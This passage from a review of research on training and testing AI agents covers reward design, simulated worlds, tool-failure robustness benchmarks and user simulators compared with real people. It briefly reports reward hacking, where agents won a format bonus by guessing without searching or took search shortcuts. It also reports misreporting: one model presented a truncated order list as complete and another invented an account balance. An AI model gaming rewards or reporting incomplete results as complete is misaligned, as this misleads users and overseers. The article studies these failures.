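Partial credit can teach an agent to stop early. In an early experiment on a different collection, Yao and colleagues gave half the reward for the share of checks passed and the other half only for passing all of them. An agent that passed six checks out of ten and stopped would earn 30% of the full reward. Under this scheme, a model that had first imitated a narrow range of examples earned more reward as training went on, but its scores on outside tests fell. A model that had imitated a wider range improved on both. The wider set was also almost six times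 as large, so variety may not be the only reason.

GRPO can also magnify a small grading error, because it divides by the standard deviation of the scores. If 15 of 16 attempts get the same score and one scores higher, that attempt's advantage is 3.75 whether it leads by 0.1 or by a full point. Chang and colleagues had this problem when they trained Rufus-Air to search the web and used a language model as the judge. When they stopped dividing by the standard deviation, the model did better at every check on held-out questions than one trained with the division. They also removed a bonus for putting the answer in the required format, because the model had learned to get it by guessing without searching.

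### Fictional people and a simulated shop

*PhantomEnvironments* (Kabra, Saravana Selvam and colleagues, 2026) avoided most verifier faults by generating every fact by rule. A program invented 1,000 people, with families, friends, jobs and hobbies, and wrote an article about each from a template. An agent must search the articles to answer questions such as "Who is the friend of the parent of Alice?", with up to seven links in the chain. A logic program works out the answers, so the verifier always has the correct ones.

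Agents trained on about 55,000 of these questions did equally well in a new world of 1,000 invented people, and they also got better at finding real information. The table compares one Qwen2.5-7B model trained this way with another trained on 55,000 real questions, most of which can be answered from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. Scores are out of 100 and give partial credit for overlapping words.

| Test | Before training | Fictional training | Real training |
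|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (2018 Wikipedia) | 44.2 | 62.2 | 74.1 |
| SynthWorlds, real names | 23.6 | 40.3 | 43.2 |
| SynthWorlds, invented names | 15.6 | 41.8 | 33.8 |
| FRAMES (2023 Wikipedia) | 16.2 | 34.9 | 30.7 |

The two SynthWorlds tests differ only in whether their facts are real. Real training did better on the version with real names, where a model can rely on what it remembers, and worse on the invented one. Fictional training made the model about equally good at both. The advantage of fictional training depended on the model, though, and for Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-4-mini, real training was still ahead on the newer tests overall.

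Kabra and colleagues also made the questions more complicated. Adding comparisons, such as which of two people is older, helped mainly with real comparison questions. Adding descriptions, such as "the friend whose hobby is reading", made transfer worse. A rare detail often let the agent find the right article by pasting the whole question into the search engine. The verifier was right throughout training, but the agent was rewarded for this shortcut and didn't learn to break the question down. When later asked which song Paul McCartney wrote for the performer of "Valotte", it repeated nearly the same search six times and gave the wrong song. An agent trained on plain chains first looked up the performer, Julian Lennon, and then found "Hey Jude".

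The team concludes that the number of links matters more for transfer than comparisons or descriptions do. The experiment shows that plain chains worked best overall, but it did not test whether models learn more from long chains than from short ones, because all three versions had chains of up to seven links.

Corecraft takes the opposite approach and simulates one workplace in great detail: customer support at an online shop for computer parts. It has 23 tools and more than 2,500 linked records of customers, orders, products and policies. Experts wrote the tasks and grading criteria. The records include conflicting dates, and searches stop at a fixed number of results without a warning. When GPT-5.2 had to find all of a product's orders for November, its search returned only the ten most recent, and it reported them as the full list.

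In *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained GLM 4.6, a 357-billion-parameter model, for one pass through 1,000 of these tasks. Its success rate on 150 held-out tasks rose from 25.37% to 36.76%. It also improved outside the shop, from 68.7% to 76.1% on a test of retail support and from 18.8% to 25.6% on Toolathlon, which covers 32 applications, most of them very different from a support desk. The share of Toolathlon tasks it solved in all three runs nearly doubled, from 9.3% to 17.6%.

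Surge AI, which supplies human-made training data to AI developers, built Corecraft and wrote the paper. The paper doesn't state whether Surge sells the environment, but it presents Corecraft as the first of a suite, so the company has an interest in showing that such environments work. Mehta and colleagues credit the transfer to quality, diversity and realism, but they did not train on a simplified version of the shop for comparison, which they list as future work.

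### Realism, number and difficulty

PhantomEnvironments trained agents on template-written articles that look nothing like Wikipedia, yet the agents learned to search Wikipedia. This result is hard to reconcile with the view that training needs realistic detail. The training seems to have helped because the fictional questions required the same decisions as real ones, such as what to look up next. When rare details removed the need for those decisions, transfer got worse. A support agent has to make different decisions, such as whether a list of orders is complete, and may need a simulation with messy records to learn to make them.

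The evidence that greater numbers help is stronger for rules than for tasks. In *RLVE*, adding environments helped more than adding data from the same ones, whereas in TMax, going from four subject areas to eight added almost nothing.

Sancaktar and colleagues tested how difficulty affects training, using 3,036 problems at each of three levels. A larger model had solved the easy problems 81% to 91% of the time, the medium ones 41% to 59% and the hard ones 5% to 16%. Medium problems gave the best balance. The model improved quickly on easy problems but gained less on harder tests, and it learned slowly from hard problems. With GRPO, a model learns nothing from a problem if all its attempts get the same result. If it solves a problem 5% of the time, the chance that all eight attempts fail is 0.95⁸, or 66%. At 50%, all eight attempts get the same result less than 1% of the time.

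How hard a problem is depends on the model attempting it, so Sancaktar and colleagues' generator adjusts the difficulty to suit a student model. A language model writes a problem, the student attempts it repeatedly, and the language model writes an easier or harder version based on the success rate. In one case, the student succeeded in 88% of its attempts to count the ways dice could add up to a total. The generator then limited the number of dice, and the success rate fell to 25%.

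Few of these experiments compare two kinds of training on equal terms:

| Comparison | What the researchers held equal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One problem type or four (Sancaktar and colleagues) | Problems and training steps | Four types better on maths |
| Easy, medium or hard (Sancaktar and colleagues) | Problems and training steps | Medium best overall |
| Fictional or real questions (Kabra and colleagues) | Questions, each used once | Depends on the test and the model |
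| Filtered or random tasks (Yao and colleagues) | Number of tasks | Filtered better by 1.7 points |
| RIVER or all of TMax (Yao and colleagues) | Starting models | RIVER better with fewer tasks |

The table omits the results for Corecraft, Rufus-Air and CodeGym because they compare a model only with itself before training. The comparisons it includes don't hold computing power exactly constant, since the same number of questions or steps can involve episodes of very different lengths. A seven-link chain takes more searches than a typical real question, so Kabra and colleagues probably used more computing power per question when training on fictional questions than on real ones.

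## Training against typos, duplicate tools and failing services

Developers usually train tool-using agents on clear requests and working tools. In real use, people make typos, two tools may have the same name, and services go down. In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested whether adding such faults to the training examples removes the errors they cause. Their training method, ToolRL-DR, applies domain randomisation to tool use. It varies the wording of requests, the list of tools and the tools' descriptions, much as a robot's simulator might vary friction and lighting.

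### Four places where a tool call can go wrong

In one of the benchmark's tasks, the user asks for the capital of Brazil. The agent has three tools, which look up a country's capital, largest city and population, and it should call the first with "Brazil" as the country. Zhou and colleagues disturb such calls in four places:

| Place | Disturbance in the test | A real software fault |
|---|---|---|
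| What the agent reads | Typos in the request, or reworded requests and descriptions | A user's typo ended up in the name of the tool that the model called, which crashed the agent software LlamaIndex |
| Which tools are on offer | A second tool with the same name, or extra tools that do something similar | Two servers supplied tools with the same name, and OpenAI's agent software hung |
| Descriptions used to choose a tool | Misleading names or descriptions, often about cost or speed | A misleading description of a search filter led to searches that returned every record |
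| What happens when the tool runs | An error message in place of the first result | LangChain set no time limit on requests by default, so an agent could wait forever for a slow tool |

The team matched each of its 22 kinds of disturbance to a bug report or a published study. For 18 of them, a single report describes the same fault. The team matched the other four to reports of related problems. The reports show that these faults happen, but not how often.

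### What the benchmark found

AgentRobustBench has 199 clean tasks from five existing benchmarks and 3,522 disturbed samples made from them. A program checks whether the model makes the right tool call. To test a run-time failure, the program responds to the model's first call with an error message and grades the model's next message. Zhou and colleagues tested 21 models, including OpenAI's o4-mini and open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.

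| Disturbance | Kinds | Average fall in accuracy (points) | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy text | 4 | 3 | 1 to 5 |
| Duplicate or similar tools | 6 | 15 | −1 to 20 |
| Misleading descriptions | 6 | 41 | 32 to 51 |
| Run-time failures | 6 | 29 | 17 to 58 |

Typos lowered models' scores by between 3 and 13 points, a larger effect than the small figure for noisy text as a whole. Rewording a request or a description usually made little difference.

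Larger models did better on clean tasks, but their accuracy did not reliably fall less when something went wrong. Run-time failures lowered the accuracy of LoopTool, a model trained to use tools, by 30 points in its 8-billion-parameter version and 40 points in its 32-billion-parameter version. For Qwen3, the drops at the same sizes were 29 and 38 points. The larger versions were still more accurate across all the disturbed samples, at 50.8% against 47.6% for LoopTool and 52.4% against 44.8% for Qwen3. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) also reports that the larger of two models did not keep a larger share of its fault-free score.

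### Doubtful marking

Much of the 41-point fall comes from two of the six kinds of misleading description, in which the correct tool has an abbreviated name. For the Brazil question, the team added a tool called `cou_info.cap` and made it the only right answer. A model that called `country_info.capital`, previously the right answer, now got zero, although the user's question was the same.

Zhou and colleagues blame the model for choosing a tool by its name and ignoring the description, but it is hard to see why the original tool had become the wrong choice. No model got more than 22% of the samples right in either of these two kinds. o4-mini lost 60 points on them, compared with 13 on the other four.

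The scoring of run-time failures is also questionable. One error message is for invalid or expired credentials, and another is for exceeding the number of requests allowed per minute. The benchmark gives full marks for repeating the call at once, which is unlikely to help in either case. o4-mini scored 62% after a timeout, 10% after the credentials error and 7% after the rate limit. Some of those low scores may come from sensible decisions to stop.

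The program also checks only the call. In a banking task, one model got full marks for making the right call, even though it invented a balance of $1,000 in the same message.

### Replacing clean examples with disturbed ones

ToolRL is an earlier public method that uses GRPO to train models to call tools. Zhou and colleagues used the same starting model (Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct), code and settings, but changed the training examples, of which there were about 4,000. They drew the disturbances evenly from the 16 kinds that affect text, tools and descriptions. They trained one model, ToolRL-DR-Full, only on disturbed examples, and another, ToolRL-DR-Mixed, on about half disturbed and half clean examples. Neither model was trained on run-time failures, because the training examples were fixed texts and no tools ran.

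The table gives accuracy in per cent and falls in percentage points.

| | Starting model | ToolRL (clean examples) | ToolRL-DR-Mixed | ToolRL-DR-Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean tasks | 60.8 | 63.8 | 65.8 | 64.3 |
| Accuracy on all disturbed samples | 39.0 | 40.4 | 46.1 | 46.3 |
| Fall from noisy text | 1.4 | 2.0 | 4.9 | 0.9 |
| Fall from duplicate or similar tools | 19.5 | 14.3 | 15.2 | 14.7 |
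| Fall from misleading descriptions | 44.6 | 45.0 | 36.4 | 33.1 |
| Fall from run-time failures | 23.7 | 31.5 | 23.2 | 23.1 |

Compared with ToolRL, ToolRL-DR-Full closed about 26% of the gap for misleading descriptions and 27% for run-time failures, with no loss on clean tasks. The 95% intervals are about 6.5 points either side for clean accuracy, 1.6 for accuracy on all disturbed samples and 7 for each fall in accuracy. Differences between the models are more certain than those intervals indicate, because the same tests were used for every model. Both new models showed statistically significant improvements over ToolRL for misleading descriptions and for run-time failures (p < 0.001 for each). The intervals don't cover chance differences between training runs, and the team trained each of its models only once.

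Average accuracy on the four kinds of misleading descriptions without abbreviated names rose from 27.5% with ToolRL to 44.1% with ToolRL-DR-Full, so the doubtful marking doesn't explain the improvement on misleading descriptions.

Training with duplicate tools, by contrast, did not reduce the errors they cause. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a 3-billion-parameter model lacks the capacity to tell such tools apart.

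The team also says that training on more disturbed examples leads to smaller falls in performance. Their results show this pattern only for misleading descriptions, where the model trained on half-clean data came between the other two. For run-time failures, half as many disturbed examples worked as well as the full number, and for noisy text the half-clean model had the largest fall of the three.

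A further experiment tested how much of the improvement on one fault depended on practising that fault. The team trained one model on noisy text and duplicate tools, and another on these plus misleading descriptions, with the same number of examples. Accuracy on misleading descriptions was 18.8% for ToolRL, 23.0% for the first model and 30.3% for the second. The first model's 4.2-point gain over ToolRL has a 95% interval of 1.6 to 6.8 points. Over a third of the second model's 11.5-point gain therefore came from training on noisy text and duplicate tools, and the rest came from adding misleading descriptions.

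### Did the model learn to retry?

Zhou and colleagues attribute the better handling of run-time failures to a habit of retrying, which the model learned from difficult examples and then applied to errors it had never seen. They ran 1,194 run-time tests on each model. These counts follow from their figures:

| Model's message after the error | ToolRL | ToolRL-DR-Full |
|---|---|---|
| Right call | 386 | 492 |
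| Wrong call | 428 | 462 |
| No call | 380 | 240 |

ToolRL-DR-Full gave up less often than ToolRL. After a timeout in the banking task with the invented balance, ToolRL asked the user for an access token that the user had already supplied, when it only needed to repeat its call. But the counts would look much the same if the new training had just made the model more likely to call a tool, whatever message it received. The model's score after the credentials error rose from 11% to 22%, even though repeating the call there is probably pointless.

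The starting model lost 23.7 points to run-time failures, almost the same as ToolRL-DR-Full. Training on clean examples increased the loss to 31.5 points, and training on disturbed examples avoided that increase. Much of the apparent transfer may therefore come from avoiding the damage done by training on clean examples, as when Liu, Guan and colleagues added irrelevant text to their training environments. ToolRL-DR-Full did make correct calls after errors more often than the starting model (41.2% against 37.1%), but it was also 3.5 points better on clean tasks.

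Training the model to imitate correct calls, without reinforcement learning, did much more damage. That version scored 60% on clean tasks and 3.5% after a timeout.

Several tests could separate a habit of retrying from a general readiness to call tools. Researchers could count only cases where the model's first call was right, and check whether it repeats that call or changes it. They could include tasks in which the agent should stop or switch to another tool. They could also make the error recur, which should give a persistent model its greatest advantage. Zhou and colleagues did this with ToolRL, whose accuracy fell from 47.7% after one timeout to 14.6% when the timeout could recur up to three times, but they did not report this result for ToolRL-DR-Full.

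### When retrying is the wrong response

All of AgentRobustBench's tasks are single-turn, and every run-time error occurs on the first call. An agent that always retries can do well because it never has to work around a failure. *Bench2Robust* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by fixing in advance what each episode requires. In some episodes, the agent can succeed by retrying. In others, one tool stays blocked and the agent must use a substitute. In the rest, every route is blocked and the agent should hand the problem to a person.

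They used longer tasks, mostly in customer service. Each tool call had a 40% chance of failing or returning bad data, up to five times per episode. Seven models, ranging from 4 billion to at least 235 billion parameters, attempted ten sets of tasks. Success fell in 69 of the 70 combinations of model and task set, by up to 46.7 points. Size did not solve the problem here either, as Qwen3-235B lost between 6 and 34 points.

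The team then trained Qwen3-4B on all three kinds of episode. During training, the model's instructions included notes on which tools could replace each other and how often agents had recovered from each error. This table gives success on 402 new retail tasks with failing tools:

| | Without notes | With notes |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.1% | 36.9% |
| After training | 26.4% | 40.8% |

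Training helped, but giving the untrained model the notes helped much more. Even with both training and notes, the model scored far below the 64% it reached when the tools worked. Without notes, the trained model gained only 2.7 points on airline tasks and 1.5 on a general test of tool calls. These results suggest that much of what an agent needs is information about its particular tools, which a general habit of retrying can't supply.

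The study doesn't show whether the model learned when to stop. Training didn't reward it for stopping correctly, and the final tests left out the episodes in which every route was blocked.

Retrying can also do harm. If a payment goes through but the confirmation times out, retrying may charge the customer twice. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues left this case out, because in their simulator a call that returns an error never takes effect. Agents can also get stuck repeating a call. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) cites a benchmark in which agents called the same tool three or more times in a row in up to 22.2% of trials. In the scientific tasks of *SciAgentGym* (2026), weak models repeated failed calls, and recovery depended on breaking out of the loop.

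### Larger models and longer tasks

Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) give the clearest support for training larger models with disturbances in *Learning to Act under Noise*. They trained Qwen3 models with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters on long service tasks such as returning goods and ordering food. Some simulated users were vague or changed their minds, and some tools failed or returned incomplete or misleading results.

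For each task, at most half of the model's attempts had disturbances. Training started without any, and the program added more when success on disturbed attempts came within five points of success on clean ones. It also calculated GRPO's advantages separately for the two groups, so it never compared a disturbed attempt with an easier, clean one.

In six service domains, this training raised success under disturbance by 1 to 7 points over the same algorithm with clean training. It also raised success on clean tasks by 0.5 to 3 points. The amount of disturbance mattered, as these results for the 8-billion-parameter model on food delivery show:

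| Training | Disturbed test | Clean test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.75% | 13.75% |
| Clean attempts only | 16.00% | 21.25% |
| Disturbance in every attempt | 13.25% | 14.75% |
| Disturbance in up to half, added gradually | 21.50% | 22.25% |

Training with disturbances in every attempt gave worse results than training with none, even on the disturbed test. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) reports a similar limit for a 3-billion-parameter agent. Random tool failures during training did little harm at rates up to 5%, but higher rates clearly reduced the agent's success on clean tests.

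ToolRL-DR-Full avoided this harm even though it was trained entirely on disturbed examples, perhaps because its tasks needed only one call. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) points out that GRPO scores each attempt as a whole, so if an agent recovers from a failure but then gets the final answer wrong, training makes that recovery less likely. Frequent failures may produce many such attempts.

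The agents trained by Chen, Cai and colleagues became more robust without making more tool calls. On disturbed retail tasks, the 8-billion-parameter model made 11.4 calls per episode, down from 13.9 before training. In one episode, the untrained model found the orders that a customer wanted to return, then started recommending desk lamps and never processed the return. The trained model returned both items. In 78% of the 23 retail tasks that only the trained model solved under disturbance, the untrained model had gathered the necessary information but failed to take the final action. Like ToolRL-DR-Full, the trained model was more likely to make the call that the task required, but it also made fewer unnecessary ones.

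### Mistakes by the agent and errors without a message

Repeating a call can work when a service fails briefly, but an agent has to change the call if the call itself was wrong. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) compares a model before and after reinforcement learning, starting both versions from the same 191 situations in which a call had just failed. The trained model corrected the call in 41.4% of cases and the original in 27.2%. In one case, the trained model removed an argument that the tool didn't accept.

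A model can improve further by practicing on its own mistakes. The method in *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (2026) takes a failed attempt, adds an explanation of the error, and has the model try several ways to recover. This raised Qwen3-8B's recovery rate by 5.7 points.

Some faults produce no error message. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) tested five agents with 12 kinds of fault, including values a week out of date. The best agent passed 105 of 120 scenarios and the weakest passed 77. The agents usually failed by confidently using wrong information from a tool. AgentRobustBench has no such test, and a habit of retrying after errors would not help an agent that sees no error.

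Bench2Robust includes silent faults, such as figures that are wrong by 10% to 25%. The untrained model succeeded in 33.8% of episodes with this fault. Its success rate fell to 29.2% with the notes but rose to 39.8% with both the notes and training.

Bench2Robust, like AgentRobustBench, simulates its failures, and a 40% fault rate is a stress test, not an estimate of how often real services fail. When Chen, Nguyen and colleagues lowered the rate to 5%, the combined benefit of training and notes fell from 22 points to 9.

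## Simulated users and real people

A service agent has to deal with customers as well as tools, and during training a second language model usually plays the customer. This model, the user simulator, is part of the environment because its replies determine what the agent sees next. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes UserRL, a collection of such environments for tasks including persuasion, travel planning and tool use.

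Researchers use simulators mainly because they cost less than people. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) needed about 100,000 simulated conversations and about three days to train one small assistant. They also paid people $10 each to try finished assistants for at least five turns. At that price, using people for a single training run would cost about $1 million. Simulators also let researchers repeat a test under the same conditions and avoid exposing the public to half-trained models.

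Many tests of agents use simulated customers too. For example, Du and colleagues used them to measure CodeGym's gain on τ-Bench. A simulator that behaves unrealistically can therefore distort both what an agent learns and how good the agent appears to be.

### One simulated service conversation

τ-bench has tasks set in an online shop and an airline. Each task comes with instructions for the customer, a database, and policies that the agent must follow. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, describe a task in which a customer called Daiki Johnson wants to return an air purifier. With GPT-4o as the customer, it went like this:

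1. GPT-4o read the customer's instructions, which the agent could not see, and wrote that it wanted to return an air purifier that wasn't working well.
2. The agent asked for a name, a ZIP code and, if possible, an order number.
3. GPT-4o gave the name and ZIP code in a full sentence and added that it didn't remember the order number.
4. The agent found the order in the database.
5. GPT-4o confirmed that it wanted to return only the purifier and get the refund through PayPal.

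At the end of a conversation, the verifier gives a score of 1 if the database matches the expected final state and 0 if it doesn't.

GPT-4o, playing the user, finished in three turns, while a person with the same instructions took eight. The person typed only a name and ZIP code, which the agent couldn't verify. They then tried a username, but weren't sure which order it was when the agent asked.

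### The same tasks with 451 people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues recruited 451 adults in the United States to play the customers in 165 τ-bench tasks. Three separate groups each covered every task, producing 495 conversations. Everyone talked to the same agent, GPT-5.2, and then filled in a survey about it. A language model checked whether the participants had played their roles properly, and the researchers kept only the conversations that passed.

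The team then ran the same tasks and agent with 31 simulators, of which 27 were general-purpose models and four were specially trained to imitate users or write like people.

The study distinguishes two gaps. The behavioural gap is the difference between how simulated and real users act in a conversation. The evaluative gap is the difference between an automatic judgement of a conversation and that of the person who took part.

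To measure the behavioural gap, the researchers compared four things: style, how users give information, how they express doubt or ask for clarification, and how they react when something goes wrong. These are some of the results, as shares of the customer's messages:

| Feature of the message | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite words, such as "please" | 15.3% | 49.0% |
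| Uncertainty, such as "I think" | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| A change of approach, such as "instead" | 8.4% | 19.1% |

They turned each pair of figures into a similarity score:

similarity = 100 × 2 × (smaller figure) / (sum of the two figures)

Identical figures score 100. GPT-4o scored 48 for polite words and 7 for short messages. Averaged over all style features, the most human-like simulator scored 61, while the three groups of people scored 87 when compared with each other.

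The counts are approximate because they depend on matching words. The team also counted changes of approach and angry words in all messages, not just in those that followed a mistake by the agent. Still, their examples show the expected contrast. When the agent found the wrong flight reservation, one person just repeated that it was wrong, while GPT-4o apologised and asked the agent to help find the right one.

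The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people, as scored automatically. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the easiest. A developer who tested only with that simulator would miss about two in five of the failures that occurred with people.

The agent did worse with the four specialised simulators than with people, which Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute to the simulators' trouble following complicated instructions. A simulator can therefore make a task harder without being realistic. It could even give the agent the same success rate as it has with people, by making some tasks too easy and confusing the agent in others.

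Newer models haven't obviously closed this gap. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reports that a GPT-5.5 agent succeeded 82.4% to 84.4% of the time when three leading models played the customer, and 63.6% of the time with people. The figure for people is identical to the earlier one for GPT-5.2. If it comes from those conversations, part of the difference may be because GPT-5.5 is a better agent.

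### When the score and the customer disagree

Developers can also have a language model fill in the customer's survey. GPT-5.1's ratings were much more favorable than those of the people who had taken part in the conversations. On a three-point question about whether the agent seemed human-like, its average answer was 1.11 points higher. It also gave higher ratings for willingness to use the agent again, but was slightly less likely to mark the task as completed.

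τ-bench's automatic score often disagreed with people as well. Of the conversations that scored 0, people judged 70.6% successful. Of those that scored 1, they judged 33% unsuccessful or only partly successful. Their ratings of efficiency and other qualities were almost the same whether the score was 0 or 1.

The person can be wrong in these cases. A customer may leave happy without noticing that the agent changed the wrong record. An agent may also be right to refuse a request that the policy forbids, and 81% of the conversations in which people reported such a refusal scored 1. But the automatic score can be wrong too, for example when the agent finds a valid solution that doesn't match the expected final state. Later audits have found faults in τ-bench's tasks and scoring, and more varied customers would not correct them.

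The participants were also only pretending to have an air purifier to return. Real customers may be more persistent or more upset, and people in other countries may write differently.

### Behaviour that simulators miss or invent

The τ-bench study compares averages, which can hide a lack of variety among simulated users. If half of real users write one word and half write a long paragraph, a simulator that always writes a medium-length message could match the average length without resembling any real user.

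Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) compared the whole distribution of real users' behaviour with that of 24 simulators in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*. They started with 5,000 real conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. A language model summarised what each user wanted, and each simulator then pursued the same goal in a conversation with a fixed assistant.

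Another language model described the user's behaviour in every conversation, including how they made requests, gave background and responded to answers, but left out the topic. A program converted the descriptions into numerical vectors and sorted these into 500 clusters of similar behaviour. The researchers then used Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare each cluster's share of the real conversations with its share of the simulated ones. This measure is zero if the shares are identical and rises when simulators miss common human behaviour or add behaviour that is rare among people.

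To check the clusters, 15 people looked at sets of three descriptions, two from the same cluster, and identified the odd one out 86.7% of the time.

The table gives the distance from real users for some of the simulators. For pairs of models, the program chose one at random for each conversation.

| Compared with real users | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users with similar goals | 0.028 | 0.020 |
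| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| UserLM-8b, trained on user messages | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.297 | 0.545 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.427 | 0.613 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 | 0.226 | 0.459 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and UserLM-8b | 0.251 | 0.401 |
| Gemma 4 31B and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.346 | 0.572 |

In coding conversations, Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced users who asked for alternatives, rejected suggestions and pointed out errors. It missed terse users who gave orders and treated the conversation as a transaction. It also added a great deal of enthusiasm, with too many thanks, greetings and goodbyes.

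Combining simulators helped a little when they behaved differently from each other. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 together were closer to real users than either was alone. For coding, however, adding GPT-5.4 closed only about 9% of the gap between Gemini's distance from real users and the distance between two groups of real users. Gemma combined with Claude Haiku, which behaves similarly, did worse than Gemma alone.

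Some of the measured gap between simulated and real users may come from the set-up. The real users had talked to older versions of ChatGPT, while the simulators talked to a Qwen model, and people adapt to the assistant they are using. The short summaries of users' goals also left out background that the real users had. By contrast, UserLM-8b's results may be too favorable because its training data overlapped with the test conversations.

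### A thousand personas with the same habit

A common way to add variety is to give the simulator a persona, a short description of the person it should play. Suppose a developer asks one model to write 1,000 customers with different jobs, ages and moods, and then to play them all. Three of them might begin like this:

| Persona | First message |
|---|---|
| Patient retired teacher | "Good morning! I'd like to return the kettle from order 4471, please." |
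| Impatient lawyer | "I need to return the lamp from order 4492. Please be quick." |
| Chatty student | "Hey! Hoping to return my headphones, order 4518. They keep cutting out!" |

The tone changes, but all three customers give the item and order number at once. Suppose that 40% of real customers leave out the order number, while this model leaves it out once in 1,000 conversations. The agent would get about one chance to practise finding an order without its number with 1,000 personas and about ten with 10,000, which is 0.1% of its training in both cases. If a second simulator played half of the customers and left out the number half the time, the share would rise to about 25% with no extra personas.

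As with CoinRun's fixed coin, the personas vary in one respect, but the real difficulty comes from another that hardly varies. Using several models doesn't guarantee variety either, because they may share habits. In Mehri and colleagues' study, 30% of the comparisons between two simulators showed very similar behaviour.

Many of these habits probably come from training models to be helpful assistants. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) links using assistant models as simulated users to reduced diversity, excessive agreement and personas that drift during a conversation. Instructions only partly correct these habits. *AutoSim* (2026) reports that a model playing someone using a search tool wrote 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real users. Its developers tried several new prompts, including one with real messages as examples, but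 a classifier could still easily tell the simulated sessions from real ones.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini a more detailed persona on 50 of their tasks. They told it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and show frustration after errors. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and emotional language became rarer instead of more common. Overall, the persona made the simulator less like real users. This was a small test of one prompt, and a better prompt might work better.

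Giving a model a persona also doesn't remove its knowledge. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) compares how simulated and real users respond when an assistant challenges a position they have stated. One GPT simulator varied its level of pushback far less than real users did. Its objections depended more on whether the assistant was factually wrong, and it sometimes corrected the opinion it was supposed to hold. Showing it examples from real users didn't help, but a prompt limiting what it was supposed to know did. Three other simulators behaved more like people.

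### Assistants trained with different simulators

An unrealistic simulator could still be useful for training, so Suh and colleagues measured what assistants learned from different simulators. They trained each assistant from the same 3-billion-parameter model with GRPO, changing only the simulator. Conversations lasted up to five turns. Two language models, given the user's intended goal, then scored the assistant's helpfulness.

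All four main simulators used the same 14-billion-parameter model:

- The basic simulator followed a prompt to act as a user and wrote every user message.
- The second used a real person's first message and wrote the rest.
- The persona simulator did the same, but with a randomly chosen description, such as an impatient user, a careless typist or someone who asks side questions.
- The fine-tuned simulator had learned to predict users' messages in about 269,000 real WildChat conversations. It also started from a real first message.

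The team gave every attempt in a GRPO group the same persona from the simulator. GRPO compares the attempts in a group with each other, so if the personas had differed, an answer to an easy-going user would have tended to score better than an equally good answer to an impatient one.

They tested two of the trained assistants with 283 people. Each person worked on a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement, and saw replies from two unnamed assistants side by side. At every turn, they chose the better reply and continued from there. Counting ties as half a win, the results were:

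| Comparison | Win rate of the first | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned simulator against no extra training | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Fine-tuned against basic simulator | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |
| Basic simulator against no extra training | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |

Training with the basic simulator raised the assistant's score with that simulator from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, but produced no measurable improvement for real people. Training with the fine-tuned simulator produced a modest but clear improvement for real people.

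The team did not test the persona-trained assistant with people. They compared all the assistants on WildBench, in which a model writes the next reply in each of 1,024 real conversations and other models check it against a list of requirements. They also tested the assistants with a second fine-tuned simulator that had not been used to train any of them.

| Training | WildBench requirements met | Score with its own simulator | Score with the unfamiliar simulator |
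|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | – | 61.1 |
| Basic simulator | 53.6% | 88.5 | 73.0 |
| Real first message | 56.6% | 86.8 | 74.7 |
| Real first message and personas | 57.7% | 83.8 | 76.8 |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 61.5% | 82.5 | 82.8 |

The scores in the third column come from different simulators, some of which are easier to score well with than others. Ranking the trained assistants by that column reverses their order in both of the other tests.

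Grounding simulated users in real conversations mattered more than giving them personas. Using a real first message raised the WildBench result by 3 points, and adding personas raised it by only another 1.1. In direct comparisons, the persona-trained assistant beat the one trained without personas 51.0% of the time (±2.8 points) and lost to the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator 58.5% of the time. But the persona pool was very small, so these results don't rule out a larger benefit from a better pool.

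Enlarging the persona simulator from 14 to 32 billion parameters did not significantly improve the assistant, whereas the same change to the fine-tuned simulator raised the assistant's WildBench result from 61.5% to 64.8%. Suh and colleagues suggest that a larger model prompted to act as a user becomes more fluent but no more typical of real people, while a larger model trained on real messages learns their variety better.

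Real conversations can be useful for training even without a simulator. The team trained another assistant to write single replies within recorded WildChat conversations, and it met 61.0% of the WildBench requirements, almost as many as the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator. WildBench gives this method an advantage because it also tests single replies to fixed conversations. In longer exchanges with the unfamiliar simulator, the single-reply assistant scored 80.9, about two points below the other assistant.

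The fine-tuned simulator's advantage also varied by task. On WildBench, it was largest in creative writing and negligible in mathematics and coding, where success depends more on solving the problem than on understanding the user. The test with people covered only writing, so the advantage measured there is probably larger than it would be on other tasks.

### Simulators trained on people

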